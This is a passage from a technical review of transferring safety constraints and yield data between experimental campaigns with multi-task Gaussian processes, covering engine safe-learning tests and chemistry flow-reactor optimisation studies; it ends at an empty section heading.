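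The extreme case is one of the artificial tests in Anubis, where Hickman and colleagues chose the forbidden options at random. No descriptor could help, because knowing that one option was forbidden did not help predict whether its neighbours were. Every strategy failed at about the same rate, between 21% and 23%. Vetoes from several chemists could pose the same problem if nobody records who made each one.

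The two chemistry benchmarks do not establish how well descriptors work for new reagents. All the candidates combined components from fixed lists, and the results measure how quickly each search succeeded. They do not separately report the classifier's accuracy on the first composition containing an untried metal, which would be the closest equivalent to a new campaign.

### The missing test of veto transfer

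None of the studies discussed here trains a model on vetoes from one campaign and tests it in another. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but the closest ones here each lack an essential part of that design.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024) let an expert choose among several promising and clearly different experiments in each round. Their method uses the choices directly and does not model the expert, so it has no learned judgement to carry forward. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) combines expert preferences with a meta-learned surrogate, which brings in experience from related tasks through advance training on them. The expert's preferences guide the early rounds, and the method then phases them out on a fixed schedule.

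Kristiadi and colleagues also come close to testing transfer. For their tests on drug-discovery data, they simulated the expert with a model that other researchers had trained on the preferences of 35 chemists, so preferences collected in one setting guided searches in another. But because they treated the model's preferences as correct, the tests could show only that the search responded to those preferences, not whether real chemists would have made the same choices about the new molecules.

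The battery study contains most of what a direct test of transfer would need. The same four experts labelled compositions for the standard electrolyte and for the version with methyl acetate, and both tasks use the same three kinds of setting (salt concentration and two solvent ratios). Researchers could fit a rejection model to the labels from the first task and measure how well it predicts the labels from the second. Xu and colleagues instead fitted a new model for each task, and they argue that transfer learning does not suit a field with so little data on new materials.

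The experts' estimates give reason to expect only partial success. They placed the best salt concentration at about 1 M for the standard electrolyte and about 1.5 M for the methyl acetate version. A model given only concentrations and ratios would carry the 1 M figure over unchanged. The experts adjusted their estimate by considering viscosity and polarity, which are not among the three settings.

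## Sharing safety limits between two engines with multi-task Gaussian processes

When the battery experts met an unfamiliar solvent, they kept part of what they knew and adjusted the rest. A multi-task Gaussian process can do something similar with data. It uses readings from one campaign to adjust its predictions for another, and adjusts them more if it estimates that the two campaigns are closely related.

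In *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) used multi-task Gaussian processes and temperature readings from one engine to decide which settings were safe to try on a second. As in a chemistry laboratory, there is a source campaign with plenty of data, a target campaign with very little, and a safety limit. The main difference is that an engine's temperature is a measured number rather than a veto.

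### The safe set

Let $q(x)$ be the safety value at settings $x$, and suppose that a setting is safe if $q(x)$ is at least a threshold $T$. (For an upper limit such as a maximum temperature, flip the sign.) A Gaussian process predicts the safety value with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The safe set contains the settings whose predicted value clears the threshold by a chosen number of standard deviations:

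$$\mathcal{S} = \{x : \mu(x) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x) \ge T\}$$

Li and colleagues set $\beta = 4$, which requires a margin of two standard deviations, or a 97.7% probability of meeting the limit. If an experiment has several safety limits, a setting must pass the test for each. The 50 °C bath from the THF campaign would fail because it is only 1.6 standard deviations below its limit.

This kind of search starts from a few target settings that an expert knows are safe, and the software recalculates the safe set after every experiment. Li and colleagues wanted an accurate map of the engine's emissions rather than the single best setting, so their software always ran the safe setting where the model's predictions were most uncertain. This is active learning rather than Bayesian optimisation, but the safe set works the same way in both.

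The 97.7% applies to each experiment separately, and only if the model is right. If 200 experiments each independently carried the full permitted risk of 2.3%, the chance of completing them all without a violation would be about 1%. That may be acceptable if a violation means brief overheating, but not if it could burst a vessel.

### Why one campaign's data cannot reach a distant safe region

A stirred reactor might shake violently around 600 rpm, where the motor resonates with the frame, but run smoothly below 500 and above 700 rpm. A search that starts at 300 rpm will gradually extend its safe set towards 500 rpm and then stop. It will not reach the speeds above 700 rpm, although they are also safe.

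Li and colleagues prove that this happens to any search that builds its safe set from an ordinary Gaussian process, however it chooses experiments within the set. It happens because the model, like the feasibility classifier, returns to its starting assumption far from every reading. With a mean of 0 and a threshold of 0, the probability of safety there is one half, which is too low to meet any sensible safety requirement.

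The theorem makes "far" precise. Suppose there are $N$ readings with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, scaled so that their average square is at most 1, and that the kernel value between a candidate and every reading is at most $\delta$. With a prior variance of 1,

$$P(q(x) \ge T) \le \Phi\left(\frac{N\delta/\sigma_n^2 - T}{\sqrt{1 - N\delta^2/\sigma_n^2}}\right)$$

The term $N\delta/\sigma_n^2$ is the most that such distant readings could raise the predicted mean, and the denominator is the lowest value to which they could reduce the standard deviation.

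In the paper's example, a single adjustable setting has two safe regions, and the search starts with 10 readings in one of them. The noise variance is 0.01, the threshold is 0, and the fitted length scale is 0.1256. At a distance of 0.563 from every reading, the kernel value is at most 0.002. The numerator is $10 \times 0.002/0.01 = 2$ and the denominator is 0.998, so the probability of safety is at most about $\Phi(2)$, the level the two-deviation rule requires. Points further away fall below that level, and the second safe region is more than 0.7 away, so the search does not reach it.

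The radius depends on the amount of data. With 100 readings and nothing else changed, it would grow to about 0.72, and the proof alone would no longer exclude the second region. In practice, Li and colleagues find that searches don't reach as far as the bound permits. The theorem also does not cover thresholds so low that untested settings pass by default. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of −2.5 would be too low, because the mean is more than two standard deviations above it.

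An expert could avoid the problem by supplying a safe starting point in every region, but would need to know where the regions are. Li and colleagues also mention a method by Baumann and colleagues for machines that can approach danger slowly enough for an emergency stop to work. A third option is to use data from an earlier campaign, which may already cover the far side of the gap.

### Input similarity times task correlation

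To combine two campaigns, label every run with the campaign it came from. The simplest multi-task kernel multiplies the similarity of the settings by the similarity of the campaigns:

$$k\big((x,i),(x',j)\big) = B_{ij}\,k(x,x')$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the campaign labels. If both campaigns have a variance of 1, $B_{ij}$ is 1 for two runs in the same campaign and the task correlation $\rho$ for two runs in different campaigns. The formulas for the predictive mean and variance are unchanged, except that the list of results now contains the source readings followed by the target readings.

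Suppose that the threshold is 0, the prior variance 1 and the noise variance 0.01. The source campaign has one reading of 2.0 at a certain setting, and the target campaign has no data nearby. The prediction for the target at that setting is

$$\mu = \frac{2.0\,\rho}{1.01}, \qquad \sigma^2 = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1.01}$$

| Task correlation | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two deviations | In the safe set? |
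|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.78 | 0.44 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.87 | −0.74 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | No |

The break-even correlation is about 0.71, but it depends on how much the source run cleared the limit by. It would fall to 0.56 for a source reading of 3.0 and rise to 0.90 for a reading of 1.0.

More source data cannot make up for a weak correlation between campaigns. At a correlation of 0.5, even perfect knowledge of the source value leaves a standard deviation of 0.87 in the target, because this uncertainty comes from differences between the campaigns. The setting would then pass only if the source value were above about 3.5. A single-campaign model that cannot tell a THF run from a water run omits this uncertainty, so it lacks the protection the uncertainty provides.

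However, this protection depends on an accurate correlation. Suppose the model uses 0.9 when the true value is 0.5. The estimated chance of a violation is then about 3 in 100,000, but the correct figure is about 1 in 8. A target reading at that setting would expose the mistake, but getting it would mean running the unsafe experiment. A reading of −0.5, for example, would lower the predicted mean from 1.78 to −0.39, even with the wrong correlation.

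### Linear coregionalisation and the hierarchical kernel

A single correlation is often too crude. Two engines might respond almost identically to load but differently to ignition timing. The linear model of coregionalisation allows for this by adding several kernels together, each with its own length scales and its own correlation between the campaigns. Li and colleagues used two:

$$k\big((x,i),(x',j)\big) = \sum_{l=1}^{2}\left(W_lW_l^\top + \begin{pmatrix}\kappa_s & 0\\ 0 & \kappa\end{pmatrix}\right)_{ij} k_l(x,x')$$

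The vector $W_l$ contains one weight for each campaign, and these weights determine how strongly the campaigns share pattern $l$. The numbers $\kappa_s$ and $\kappa$ allow for variation specific to the source and the target, respectively. The software has to estimate all of these values from the data.

The hierarchical kernel is a more restricted version. It treats the target's safety value as the source's safety value plus a separate difference, $q_t(x) = q_s(x) + d(x)$. If $k_s$ is the kernel for the source and $k_t$ the kernel for the difference, then

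$$\begin{pmatrix} k_s & k_s \\ k_s & k_s + k_t \end{pmatrix}$$

gives the similarity within the source (top left), between the campaigns (off the diagonal) and within the target (bottom right). The correlation at a single setting is $\sqrt{k_s/(k_s+k_t)}$. If the source has a variance of 1, a difference with a variance of 0.23 gives a correlation of 0.9, and one with a variance of 3 gives 0.5. In the worked example, the predicted mean is now 1.98 whatever the correlation, and only the uncertainty changes. The setting passes as long as the variance of the difference is below about 0.97, which again corresponds to a correlation of 0.71.

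The hierarchical form is also much faster to compute. Fitting a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of readings, and a joint model must process the source data again every time a target reading arrives. With the hierarchical kernel, the software can fit the source part once, then store and reuse the slow part of the calculation. However, target data can no longer correct the parameters of the source part.

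The two kernels also behave differently when the source is irrelevant. Li and colleagues note that a multi-task model can match ordinary single-campaign performance in this case only if its kernel contains the single-campaign kernel as a special case. The linear coregionalisation kernel does, since its shared weights can be zero. The hierarchical kernel does not once its source part has been fitted to real variation, because the source function is always part of the target. The difference $d$ would then have to cancel out the source function, which takes target data.

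### Tests on engine data

Li and colleagues ran two tests on engine measurements. In both, they started the model with 500 source readings and 20 target readings, then looked up or simulated each new result instead of running an engine.

In the first experiment, both datasets came from the same prototype engine under different conditions. The search varied engine speed and air charge to learn how roughly the engine ran, subject to a temperature limit that about 53% of settings met. The transfer methods mapped the safe area with fewer than the 100 target queries allowed. The search without source data also covered the whole area but needed more queries. Almost no settings were wrongly called safe, and every query was safe.

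That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the source and target were related in the way that one of the tested methods assumes. Li and colleagues replaced the raw measurements with a simulator so that they could hold two of the engine's inputs constant, and the simulator was a linear coregionalisation model fitted to both datasets.

The second test used recordings from two related but distinct engines, so it more closely resembles a change of equipment. The task was to learn the second engine's hydrocarbon emissions while keeping its temperature within limits. About 65% of the recorded conditions met those limits. Because an engine's temperature depends on its recent history, the model's 13 inputs included past values of speed, load, air-fuel ratio and ignition angle. Each method made 200 queries.

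The hierarchical methods covered the safe area with far fewer target queries than the search without source data, without wrongly classifying more of the space as safe. They did not model emissions more accurately. The clearest safety figures are the shares of queries that turned out to be safe. The unsafe counts below come from multiplying those shares by 200.

| Method | Safe queries | Unsafe queries out of 200 | Time for the last refit |
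|---|---|---|---|
| Target data only | 95.4% | 9 | 10 seconds |
| Hierarchical, source part fixed in advance | 93.6% | 13 | 19 seconds |
| Hierarchical, fitted jointly | 94.7% | 11 | 503 seconds |
| Linear coregionalisation | 91.0% | 18 | 4,358 seconds |
| Meta-learned prior | 76.5% | 47 | None |

At the nominal risk of 2.3% per query, about 5 queries would have been unsafe. Every method exceeded that, including the search that used only target data, so much of the excess comes from the models' imperfect fit to a real engine rather than from the transfer. Using source data led to a few more unsafe queries but also a larger safe area. Choosing queries at random would have produced about 70 unsafe ones.

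Linear coregionalisation is more flexible than the hierarchical model, but it was less safe. It was overconfident at first about which settings were safe, and stabilised only after its second refit, at query 100. Li and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because it had more parameters to estimate from little target data. This is awkward for a laboratory with little target data, because the hierarchical model, which works in that situation, lacks linear coregionalisation's ability to cleanly ignore an irrelevant source.

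### Carrying over a prior instead of readings

The last row of the table shows meta-learning, a different kind of transfer. Rothfuss and colleagues proposed in 2022 to learn the model's starting assumptions, including how quickly the safety value tends to vary, from source data and to keep them fixed during the target campaign. The source readings themselves do not enter the new model's predictions, so a safe reading at 80 °C on the old engine does not directly raise the probability of safety at 80 °C on the new one.

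Learned assumptions can be dangerous if they are wrong. If the length scale is too long, for example, the model extends a safe reading to settings for which it is weak evidence. On Hartmann3, a standard test function with three settings, the method's safe share was 84%, compared with about 97% for every other method, but on some simpler functions it was as safe as the others.

The comparison also puts meta-learning at a disadvantage relative to the other methods. As Li and colleagues point out, meta-learning normally uses several source tasks to learn what the tasks have in common and what is specific to each. Here it had only one, so the data could not distinguish traits shared by all engines from peculiarities of that engine. The result is therefore a reason to avoid meta-learning from one earlier campaign, but it provides little evidence about how the method would perform in a laboratory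 with twenty earlier campaigns.

### Tests with several safe regions

Li and colleagues could not use the engine data to test whether transfer reaches separate safe regions, because they had no reliable way to count regions in noisy or high-dimensional data. They instead counted regions on artificial functions with one or two settings. On randomly generated functions with two settings, the transfer methods explored between 2.7 and 3.0 safe regions on average, compared with 1.3 for the search without source data and 1.1 for the meta-learned prior. On Branin, a standard test function, the transfer methods found both safe regions every time, while the other two methods explored only the first.

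Those functions had passed a filter. Li and colleagues generated pairs of source and target functions and kept a pair only if:

- the target had at least two separate safe regions;
- each of those regions overlapped with settings that were also safe in the source;
- at least two of the overlaps each covered more than 5% of the whole space.

They did this because the kernel measures similarity by distance, so it cannot help with a region that has no source data nearby. The filter is suitable for testing whether the method can cross a gap when the source data show that the other side is safe, but not for estimating how often they would show this. In a real laboratory, the new reactor may be safe at settings where the old one was not. The model would then leave that region unexplored, as a search without source data does.

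The filter still allows the more dangerous case, where a point is safe in the source but unsafe in the target. Wrong permissions were fairly rare, since 95% to 99% of the transfer methods' queries on the random functions were safe. But pairs with large shared safe areas are probably more alike than pairs picked at random, so these figures may overstate the method's safety. In a smaller set of Branin tests, Li and colleagues dropped the requirement for a large shared safe area when generating the source tasks. Three source tasks were clearly better than one in these tests, and adding ten readings to each task helped more than adding a fourth task.

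The first run in a new region is the riskiest of the campaign, because nearly all earlier evidence about that region comes from the other engine and is applied using a correlation estimated from data elsewhere. In the test with two engines, the 20 initial readings from the target engine came from a narrow range around the most common operating conditions. Suppose the target engine has a smaller radiator, so it runs at the same temperature as the other engine at low load but overheats at high load. If the initial readings all come from low load, the model will estimate a correlation close to 1 and have no data showing that the target engine overheats.

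### Allowing for an uncertain correlation

One response is to treat the correlation as unknown. Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023), in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, use the simple kernel, input similarity times task correlation, but consider a range of correlations instead of committing to the best estimate. Their method works as follows:

1. Before the campaign, the user chooses a prior distribution over the correlations, which can favour strong or weak ones.
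2. After each round, the software draws many correlations that are plausible given the data so far, using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard random sampling method.
3. It selects two bounding values so that the range they define contains most of the plausible correlations, say 95%.
4. It widens the safety margin enough to hold for every correlation in that range.

The new margin, measured in standard deviations, is

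$$\sqrt{\bar\beta} = \gamma\sqrt{\beta} + \lambda\,\frac{2\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert}{\sigma_n}$$

where $\sqrt{\beta}$ is the ordinary margin, $\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The factor $\gamma$ allows for the model having misjudged its own uncertainty, and $\lambda$ allows for it having misjudged the mean. Both grow as the range of plausible correlations widens. The guarantee then holds with a probability equal to the product of two confidence levels. If the correlation lies in the range with 95% probability and the ordinary bounds hold with 95% probability, the combined figure is about 90%.

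In the earlier example, suppose any correlation between 0.5 and 0.9 is plausible, and the model uses the cautious value, 0.5. Then $\gamma$ is $\sqrt{1.9/1.5}$, or 1.13, which raises the margin only from 2 to 2.25 standard deviations. But $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{0.5/0.1}$, or 2.24. With one reading of 2.0 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the second term adds 89 standard deviations, so no realistic setting could pass.

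Lübsen and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests by setting $\lambda$ to zero, to keep the bounds from becoming too conservative. They explain that the theorem protects every task at once, whereas they needed only the main one to be safe. They expect a bound for the main task alone to be less strict, which may be right, but they had not derived one. They also fixed $\beta$ at 4. The algorithm they tested is therefore less cautious than the one they proved safe.

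Without the second term, the method gives sensible results in the example. If the correlation could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the predicted mean of 0.99 is below the required margin of 2.25 × 0.87 = 1.95, so the laboratory does not run the experiment. If the data have narrowed the range to between 0.85 and 0.95, the mean of 1.68 exceeds the margin of 1.10, and the experiment can go ahead.

The tests simulated a system that synchronises lasers at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. The target was a model of the system with its nominal parameters, and the sources were two altered versions of that model. In each round the software evaluated the target once and the sources 15 times. It found the best controller settings even when the sources were heavily altered, although it then needed more target evaluations. In a test with five lasers and alterations of up to 10%, it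 found better settings than two safe searches that used no source data, and it needed fewer target evaluations. The sampling roughly doubled the computing time per round compared with an ordinary multi-task search.

Unlike the archive of an old campaign, a simulator can evaluate new settings at any time, including dangerous ones, where a wrong guess does no harm. The archive has selective labels and is likely to have the least data around the limit, where the correlation matters most.

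### Assumptions that safe runs cannot check

The widened margin protects against a wrong value of the correlation but not against a wrong form of relationship, because it still assumes one correlation for all settings. It would therefore also fail for the engine with the small radiator. Twenty readings at low load narrow the range of plausible correlations around a high value, so the margin shrinks when it should stay wide. Lübsen and colleagues also assume that the other parameters, such as the length scales, are known, that a suitable $\beta$ is available for each correlation, and that the search starts from at least one safe setting.

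The choice of $\beta$ is a problem for the whole field. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) summarises results from a longer paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). Many safe search algorithms come with a proof that, with high probability, they will never run an unsafe experiment. The proof requires a particular margin at each step, but the formula for that margin is awkward to use. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation had replaced the formula with a constant, usually 2, which forfeits the guarantee. In their numerical experiments, constant margins sometimes failed badly even in fairly easy conditions.

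They then made the correct margin practical, but the formula needs an upper limit on the function's norm, which roughly measures how large and irregular the safety function is. Fiedler and colleagues argue that there is currently no way to derive this limit from what engineers normally know about a machine. When they gave the algorithm a limit that was too low, it ran unsafe experiments. A long record of safe runs does not establish the limit either, because a function can be smooth wherever people have measured it and change abruptly elsewhere.

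Their alternative relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the safety value can change as a setting changes, which engineers can sometimes justify. Suppose the value can fall by at most 4 per unit of the setting, and measurement errors never exceed 0.1. A reading of 2.0 then guarantees that the true value is at least 1.9, so with a threshold of 0, every setting within 1.9/4, or 0.475 units, is safe. This calculation needs no kernel or correlation. A laboratory could reuse the constant on similar equipment if the physics behind it stays the same, for example if it follows from a heater's maximum power.

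The drawback is that such a guarantee extends only outwards from a safe reading and ends before the safety value can reach the limit, so it cannot cross an unsafe gap. Reaching a separate safe region requires trusting something other than the target's own readings.

All of these methods also depend on a safe starting point. The safety proof in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), for example, assumes that the initial set of settings is safe. It then shows that if all the settings in the current safe set are safe, the next set will be safe too, with high probability. A laboratory that copies a starting point from an old reactor to a new one is therefore assuming that the point is safe on the new reactor, which the proof does not establish.

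### Equipment changes that can be measured

In *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization*, König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) tuned the controller of a real motor-driven rotating axis while its operating conditions changed. They used the same multi-task kernel, but described each condition by a task parameter, and they assumed that the user knows at least one safe controller for every condition that might occur. This was easy for their drive because a rough physical model is enough to design a very cautious controller. They also write that a constant margin of 3 standard deviations is sufficient in practice. Earlier experiments on similar machines support this, but Fiedler and colleagues show why it need not hold for other machines.

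*Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (König, Krishnadas and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a positioning system for the semiconductor industry and varied the weight it carried and the size of its steps. The method assumes that someone can put a number on the change for each measurement. The advantage of a number over labels such as "engine A" and "engine B" is that the model can make predictions for conditions nobody has tried. If the task parameter is a weight, for example, the model can predict results for a new weight because the correlation between two conditions follows from how far apart their weights are.

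With a Gaussian-shaped kernel for the weight, the break-even correlation of 0.71 corresponds to a distance of 0.82 length scales. If the length scale were 2 kg, a source reading of 2.0 would be enough on its own to permit the same setting with a load up to about 1.6 kg heavier. When the new condition is too different for any setting to pass, the system sensibly returns to the controllers known to be safe for all conditions and relies on the operator's knowledge. The model's weakness is that it responds only to changes that someone has entered. If a bearing wears out while the weight stays at 5 kg, the task parameter does not change.

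### When the data are vetoes

All the methods so far learn from measured safety values. With vetoes, the model replaces the noisy reading of $q(x)$ with a Bernoulli likelihood, the distribution of a single yes-or-no outcome:

$$P(\text{allowed}\mid h_i(x)) = S(h_i(x)), \qquad P(\text{vetoed}\mid h_i(x)) = 1 - S(h_i(x))$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden function for campaign $i$, and $S$ is the S-shaped curve from the single-campaign classifier. The multi-task kernel works as before but now connects the hidden functions.

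The table shows how much information this loses. It repeats the earlier example with a task correlation of 0.9 and a prior variance of 1, but replaces the reading of 2.0 with one or ten records of a chemist allowing the same experiment:

| Source evidence | Mean for the target | Standard deviation | Mean minus two deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of 2.0 | 1.78 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| One "allowed" | 0.37 | 0.93 | −1.48 |
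| Ten times "allowed" | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

Ten approvals provide less evidence than one measurement. Even this comparison overstates their value because it treats them as independent, and a chemist who allowed an experiment on Monday will usually allow it again on Tuesday for the same reasons. Passing the test also means less than it did, because a hidden value above zero indicates only that the chemist is more likely to allow the experiment than to veto it.

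The larger loss is distance from the limit, as Li and colleagues' test with two engines illustrates. They took all 500 source readings from conditions below the temperature limit. The recorded temperatures show how the engine heats up as it approaches the limit. If each reading had only been labeled as overheating or not, all the labels would be the same, and no model could locate the boundary from them.

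The same loss makes it hard to notice that a boundary has moved. Suppose the second engine runs 10 °C hotter than the first at every setting. Twenty temperature readings from safe runs would reveal the shift, and the hierarchical kernel would capture it in the difference $d(x)$ before anyone went near the limit. If the same runs were recorded only as "allowed", the model would apply the first engine's boundary to the second unchanged, and the shift would go unnoticed until a veto or an accident.

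Vetoes are safer to collect than measurements because a chemist can judge a dangerous proposal without anyone running it. The new team can therefore collect labels on both sides of the old limit at no risk. Vetoes of settings that the old model allowed suggest that the boundary has moved, although a stricter chemist would produce the same labels.

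## Carrying yield data to new substrates and coupling agents

Chemists have tested transfer between reactions mainly with yields rather than vetoes or safety limits, so these tests cannot directly show whether a constraint transfers. They do show when a model of one reaction misleads a search on another. They are easier to interpret than tests on vetoes would be, because a chemist can check a predicted yield by running the reaction.

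### Five reactions in one flow reactor

Taylor, Felton and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Chemical Reaction Optimization Using Multi-Task Learning*, applied a multi-task Gaussian process to related reactions in an automated flow reactor, which pumps the mixture through heated tubing. Williams and Kappe (2023), in *Self-Optimizing Flow Reactors Get a Boost by Multitasking*, call this the method's first laboratory validation on a real synthesis problem.

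All five reactions close a ring by C–H activation, in which a palladium catalyst helps turn a carbon–hydrogen bond into a carbon–carbon bond. The substrate, or starting molecule, changed from one campaign to the next. The software always adjusted the same five settings:

- temperature, from 50 to 150 °C;
- time in the reactor, from 5 to 60 minutes;
- amount of catalyst, from 1 to 10 mol% (molecules of catalyst per 100 molecules of substrate);
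- solvent, from five options;
- ligand, a molecule that binds to the palladium and changes how it reacts, from four options.

The first campaign had no earlier data, so it began with 16 runs spread across the settings. The algorithm then chose 7 more. The later campaigns used data from the earlier ones in place of these initial runs.

| Case | Source data | Best conditions found | Best yield | Runs needed |
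|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | NMP, XPhos, 53 min, 89 °C, 9 mol% | 74.6% | 23 |
| 2 | Case 1 | Acetonitrile, JohnPhos, 28 min, 127 °C, 5 mol% | 84.9% | 11 |
| 3 | Cases 1 and 2 | NMP, XPhos, 60 min, 95 °C, 9 mol% | 98% | 5 |
| 4 | Cases 1 to 3 | DMSO, DPEPhos, 60 min, 150 °C, 10 mol% | 82% | 10 |
| 5 | Earlier cases | Acetonitrile, JohnPhos, 37 min, 150 °C, 6 mol% | 29% | No good yield found |

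The full conditions for cases 3 and 5 come from a review by Senthil Vel, Llobet and colleagues (2026), *Transfer learning for reaction optimisation*. For case 1, the review gives 60 minutes, 85 °C and 8 mol%, which differ slightly from the figures in the original paper.

In case 2, the source data led to a first run under conditions close to the best ones from case 1, which yielded only 14.8%, far below the prediction. That result lowered the model's estimates for similar conditions, and the search ended with a different solvent, a different ligand and a temperature 38 °C higher.

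Case 3 went much better, yielding 71% on the first run under conditions close to the best from case 2. Switching to NMP and XPhos, the best pair from case 1, raised the yield to 83%, and adjusting the other settings brought it to 98%. Case 4 forms a six-membered ring instead of a five-membered one, and the earlier conditions again gave low yields. Its best result came at the upper limits of temperature, time and catalyst. The best conditions from an earlier substrate were a good first guess in only one of the three successful transfers.

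### How much the source data saved

Cases 2 to 4 needed 52% to 78% fewer runs than case 1. Much of that reduction comes from skipping the 16 initial runs. Case 1 needed only 7 more runs after those, fewer than the totals for cases 2 and 4. The source data may have been a good substitute for the initial runs, but a search with a smaller initial set might have done equally well.

The reactions may also differ in difficulty. In case 3, two very different combinations of solvent and ligand gave more than 70% yield, so good conditions were probably common. If one in five conditions gives a good yield, five random runs have a 67% chance of including at least one good condition. If only one in fifty does, the chance is about 10%.

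Taylor and colleagues also estimate that a standard design-of-experiments approach would need more than 750 runs. They compare this with the 23 runs of case 1, which used no source data, so the comparison supports Bayesian optimisation in general but provides little evidence about transfer.

### The reaction that stayed at 29%

The substrate in case 5 has an electron-rich ring, while the others have electron-deficient ones. Taylor and colleagues conclude that it reacts too differently for the case to count as a similar task. They also tried the solvent and ligand that an earlier publication reported for this substrate, which did no better. The published reactions could take up to six hours, which is hard to achieve in a flow reactor, so the equipment may have limited the yield.

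Senthil Vel and colleagues suggest another explanation. The best conditions in case 5 use the same solvent and ligand as those in case 2, so the search may have been trapped near an earlier optimum while better conditions existed elsewhere. Repeating the search on the same substrate without the source data would help to decide between these explanations, but Taylor and colleagues describe no such test. If the repeat also stopped near 29%, the chemistry or the reactor would be the likelier cause, but if it found a much better yield, the source data would be the cause.

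The reactor's time limit also affects what the yield data mean. The original publication recommended toluene and JohnPhos for reactions lasting 2.5 to 6 hours, whereas NMP and XPhos gave the best results within 60 minutes in the first campaign. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the shorter times could explain the difference. If so, a laboratory with no time limit that reused these data would favor NMP and XPhos because of a feasibility constraint that no longer applies, even though the yields were measured correctly.

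### One helpful source and one harmful source

Before the laboratory work, Taylor and colleagues simulated Suzuki couplings, which join two carbon fragments with a palladium catalyst, to compare searches on the same reaction with and without source data. Neural networks trained on published experiments predicted the yields. Each transfer search had 96 results from one source reaction, and the researchers repeated each search 20 times.

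The target reaction joined a chloropyridine to a fluoropyridine. Senthil Vel and colleagues' review highlights two source reactions that differ in one of the joined fragments. Data from the reaction with a benzofuran fragment helped the search, while data from the one with an isoxazole fragment hurt it. All three reactions are Suzuki couplings, so being in the same named class as the target was not enough to make a reaction a good source.

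How badly the old conditions performed on the target also mattered. With one source, the search began with the ligand XantPhos, which had worked best in the source data but gave less than 25% yield on the target. Because of this poor result, the search moved to other conditions and ended with a higher yield than the search without source data. With the harmful source, the old conditions gave moderate yields on the target, which kept the search near them and made it slow to find something better. Taylor and colleagues think the source's low yields and a noisy simulation also contributed.

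A mediocre result can therefore mislead a search for longer than a clear failure. Using all four sources together reduced the problem, although a laboratory with only one earlier campaign cannot do this. With all four, the search always found the best conditions in fewer than five runs and chose one of the two best catalysts more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% without source data.

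### A new coupling agent and a less reactive amine

Wagner, Sagmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Optimizing Flow Reactions for Sustainability*, made similar comparisons with real reactions. They studied amide coupling, which joins a carboxylic acid to an amine. A coupling agent makes the acid reactive enough for the amine to attack it. The source data came from an amide coupling that they had already optimised, and Senthil Vel and colleagues describe three transfers from it:

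- **A new coupling agent.** Replacing EDCI·HCl with another agent, T3P, left the acid and the amine unchanged. The source data helped the search reach a good result quickly.
- **A less reactive amine.** The new amine was electron-poor and attacked the acid much less readily. The source data sent early runs to unproductive conditions, so the search started worse than one without them. After enough runs, it reached a comparable or better result.
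- **Both changes.** The search without source data improved steadily, while the transfer search ran many low-yield experiments.

The second result depends on when the campaign stops. A laboratory limited to a few runs would have done better to ignore the source data, while one able to do more runs would have lost little by using it and might have gained. The paper itself concludes that the source data gave no advantage with much less reactive substrates.

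Data can sometimes transfer between substrates as well as between coupling agents. Taylor and colleagues changed the substrate every time, and in case 3 the old conditions worked well. The results probably differed because Wagner's new amine had a very different reactivity, while T3P left the pattern of good and bad conditions largely intact. One coupling agent and one kind of amine are too few to establish this explanation.

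If reactivity is the relevant difference, a model could use it as a descriptor. In *Leveraging an intelligent slug flow platform for self-optimization of reaction systems*, Wagner, Neun and colleagues (2025) replaced arbitrary labels with nucleophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule attacks an electron-poor partner. Optimisation was faster and more successful with nucleophilicity than with the labels. They used it to choose among discrete options during optimisation, so whether it could have predicted the trouble with the less reactive amine remains to be tested.

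### Deciding how far to trust the source data

All these searches need a rule for how much old results should count. The simplest is to label each run with its task and include the label as an input to an ordinary Gaussian process. Faurschou and colleagues, whose work Senthil Vel and colleagues review, did this for reactions that attach benzoyl groups to sugars. Their first campaign found its best result at run 63, while the later ones, which all reused earlier data, found theirs between runs 17 and 23. However, the first campaign lasted 71 runs and three of the later ones only 24 or 25, so those three could not have found their best results much later than they did.

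The sugars also share the features that determine where the benzoyl group attaches, which probably made them good sources for each other. How the sugars are labeled can matter too. Faurschou and colleagues encoded them as integers. If a kernel treats these integers as quantities, it will rate sugar 1 as more similar to sugar 2 than to sugar 3. With a length scale of 2, the similarities are 0.88 and 0.61, and renumbering the sugars would change them even though the chemistry stayed the same.

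A multi-task Gaussian process estimates the task correlation from the data, which avoids arbitrary distances. Taylor and Wagner used this approach. It can also improve predictions outside optimization. *The Catechol Benchmark* (2025) reports a benefit from adding 283 experiments on a related reaction to 1,227 on the main one. As with the engines, however, a single correlation can be too crude.

*ActMOF* (2026), a study of how to make porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks, uses a more restricted relationship:

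$$f_{new}(x) = a + b\,f_{old}(x) + d(x)$$

Here $f_{old}$ is the model of a material studied earlier, $a$ shifts its predictions, $b$ scales them, and $d$ is a Gaussian process for the remaining difference. The hierarchical kernel used for the two engines has the same form with $a=0$ and $b=1$. If the new reaction gives half the old yield everywhere, $b=0.5$ describes the change without any correction from $d$. *ActMOF* adds the offset $a$ and restricts the slope $b$ because the new campaign starts with very few experiments.

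### Weighting models by how well they rank results

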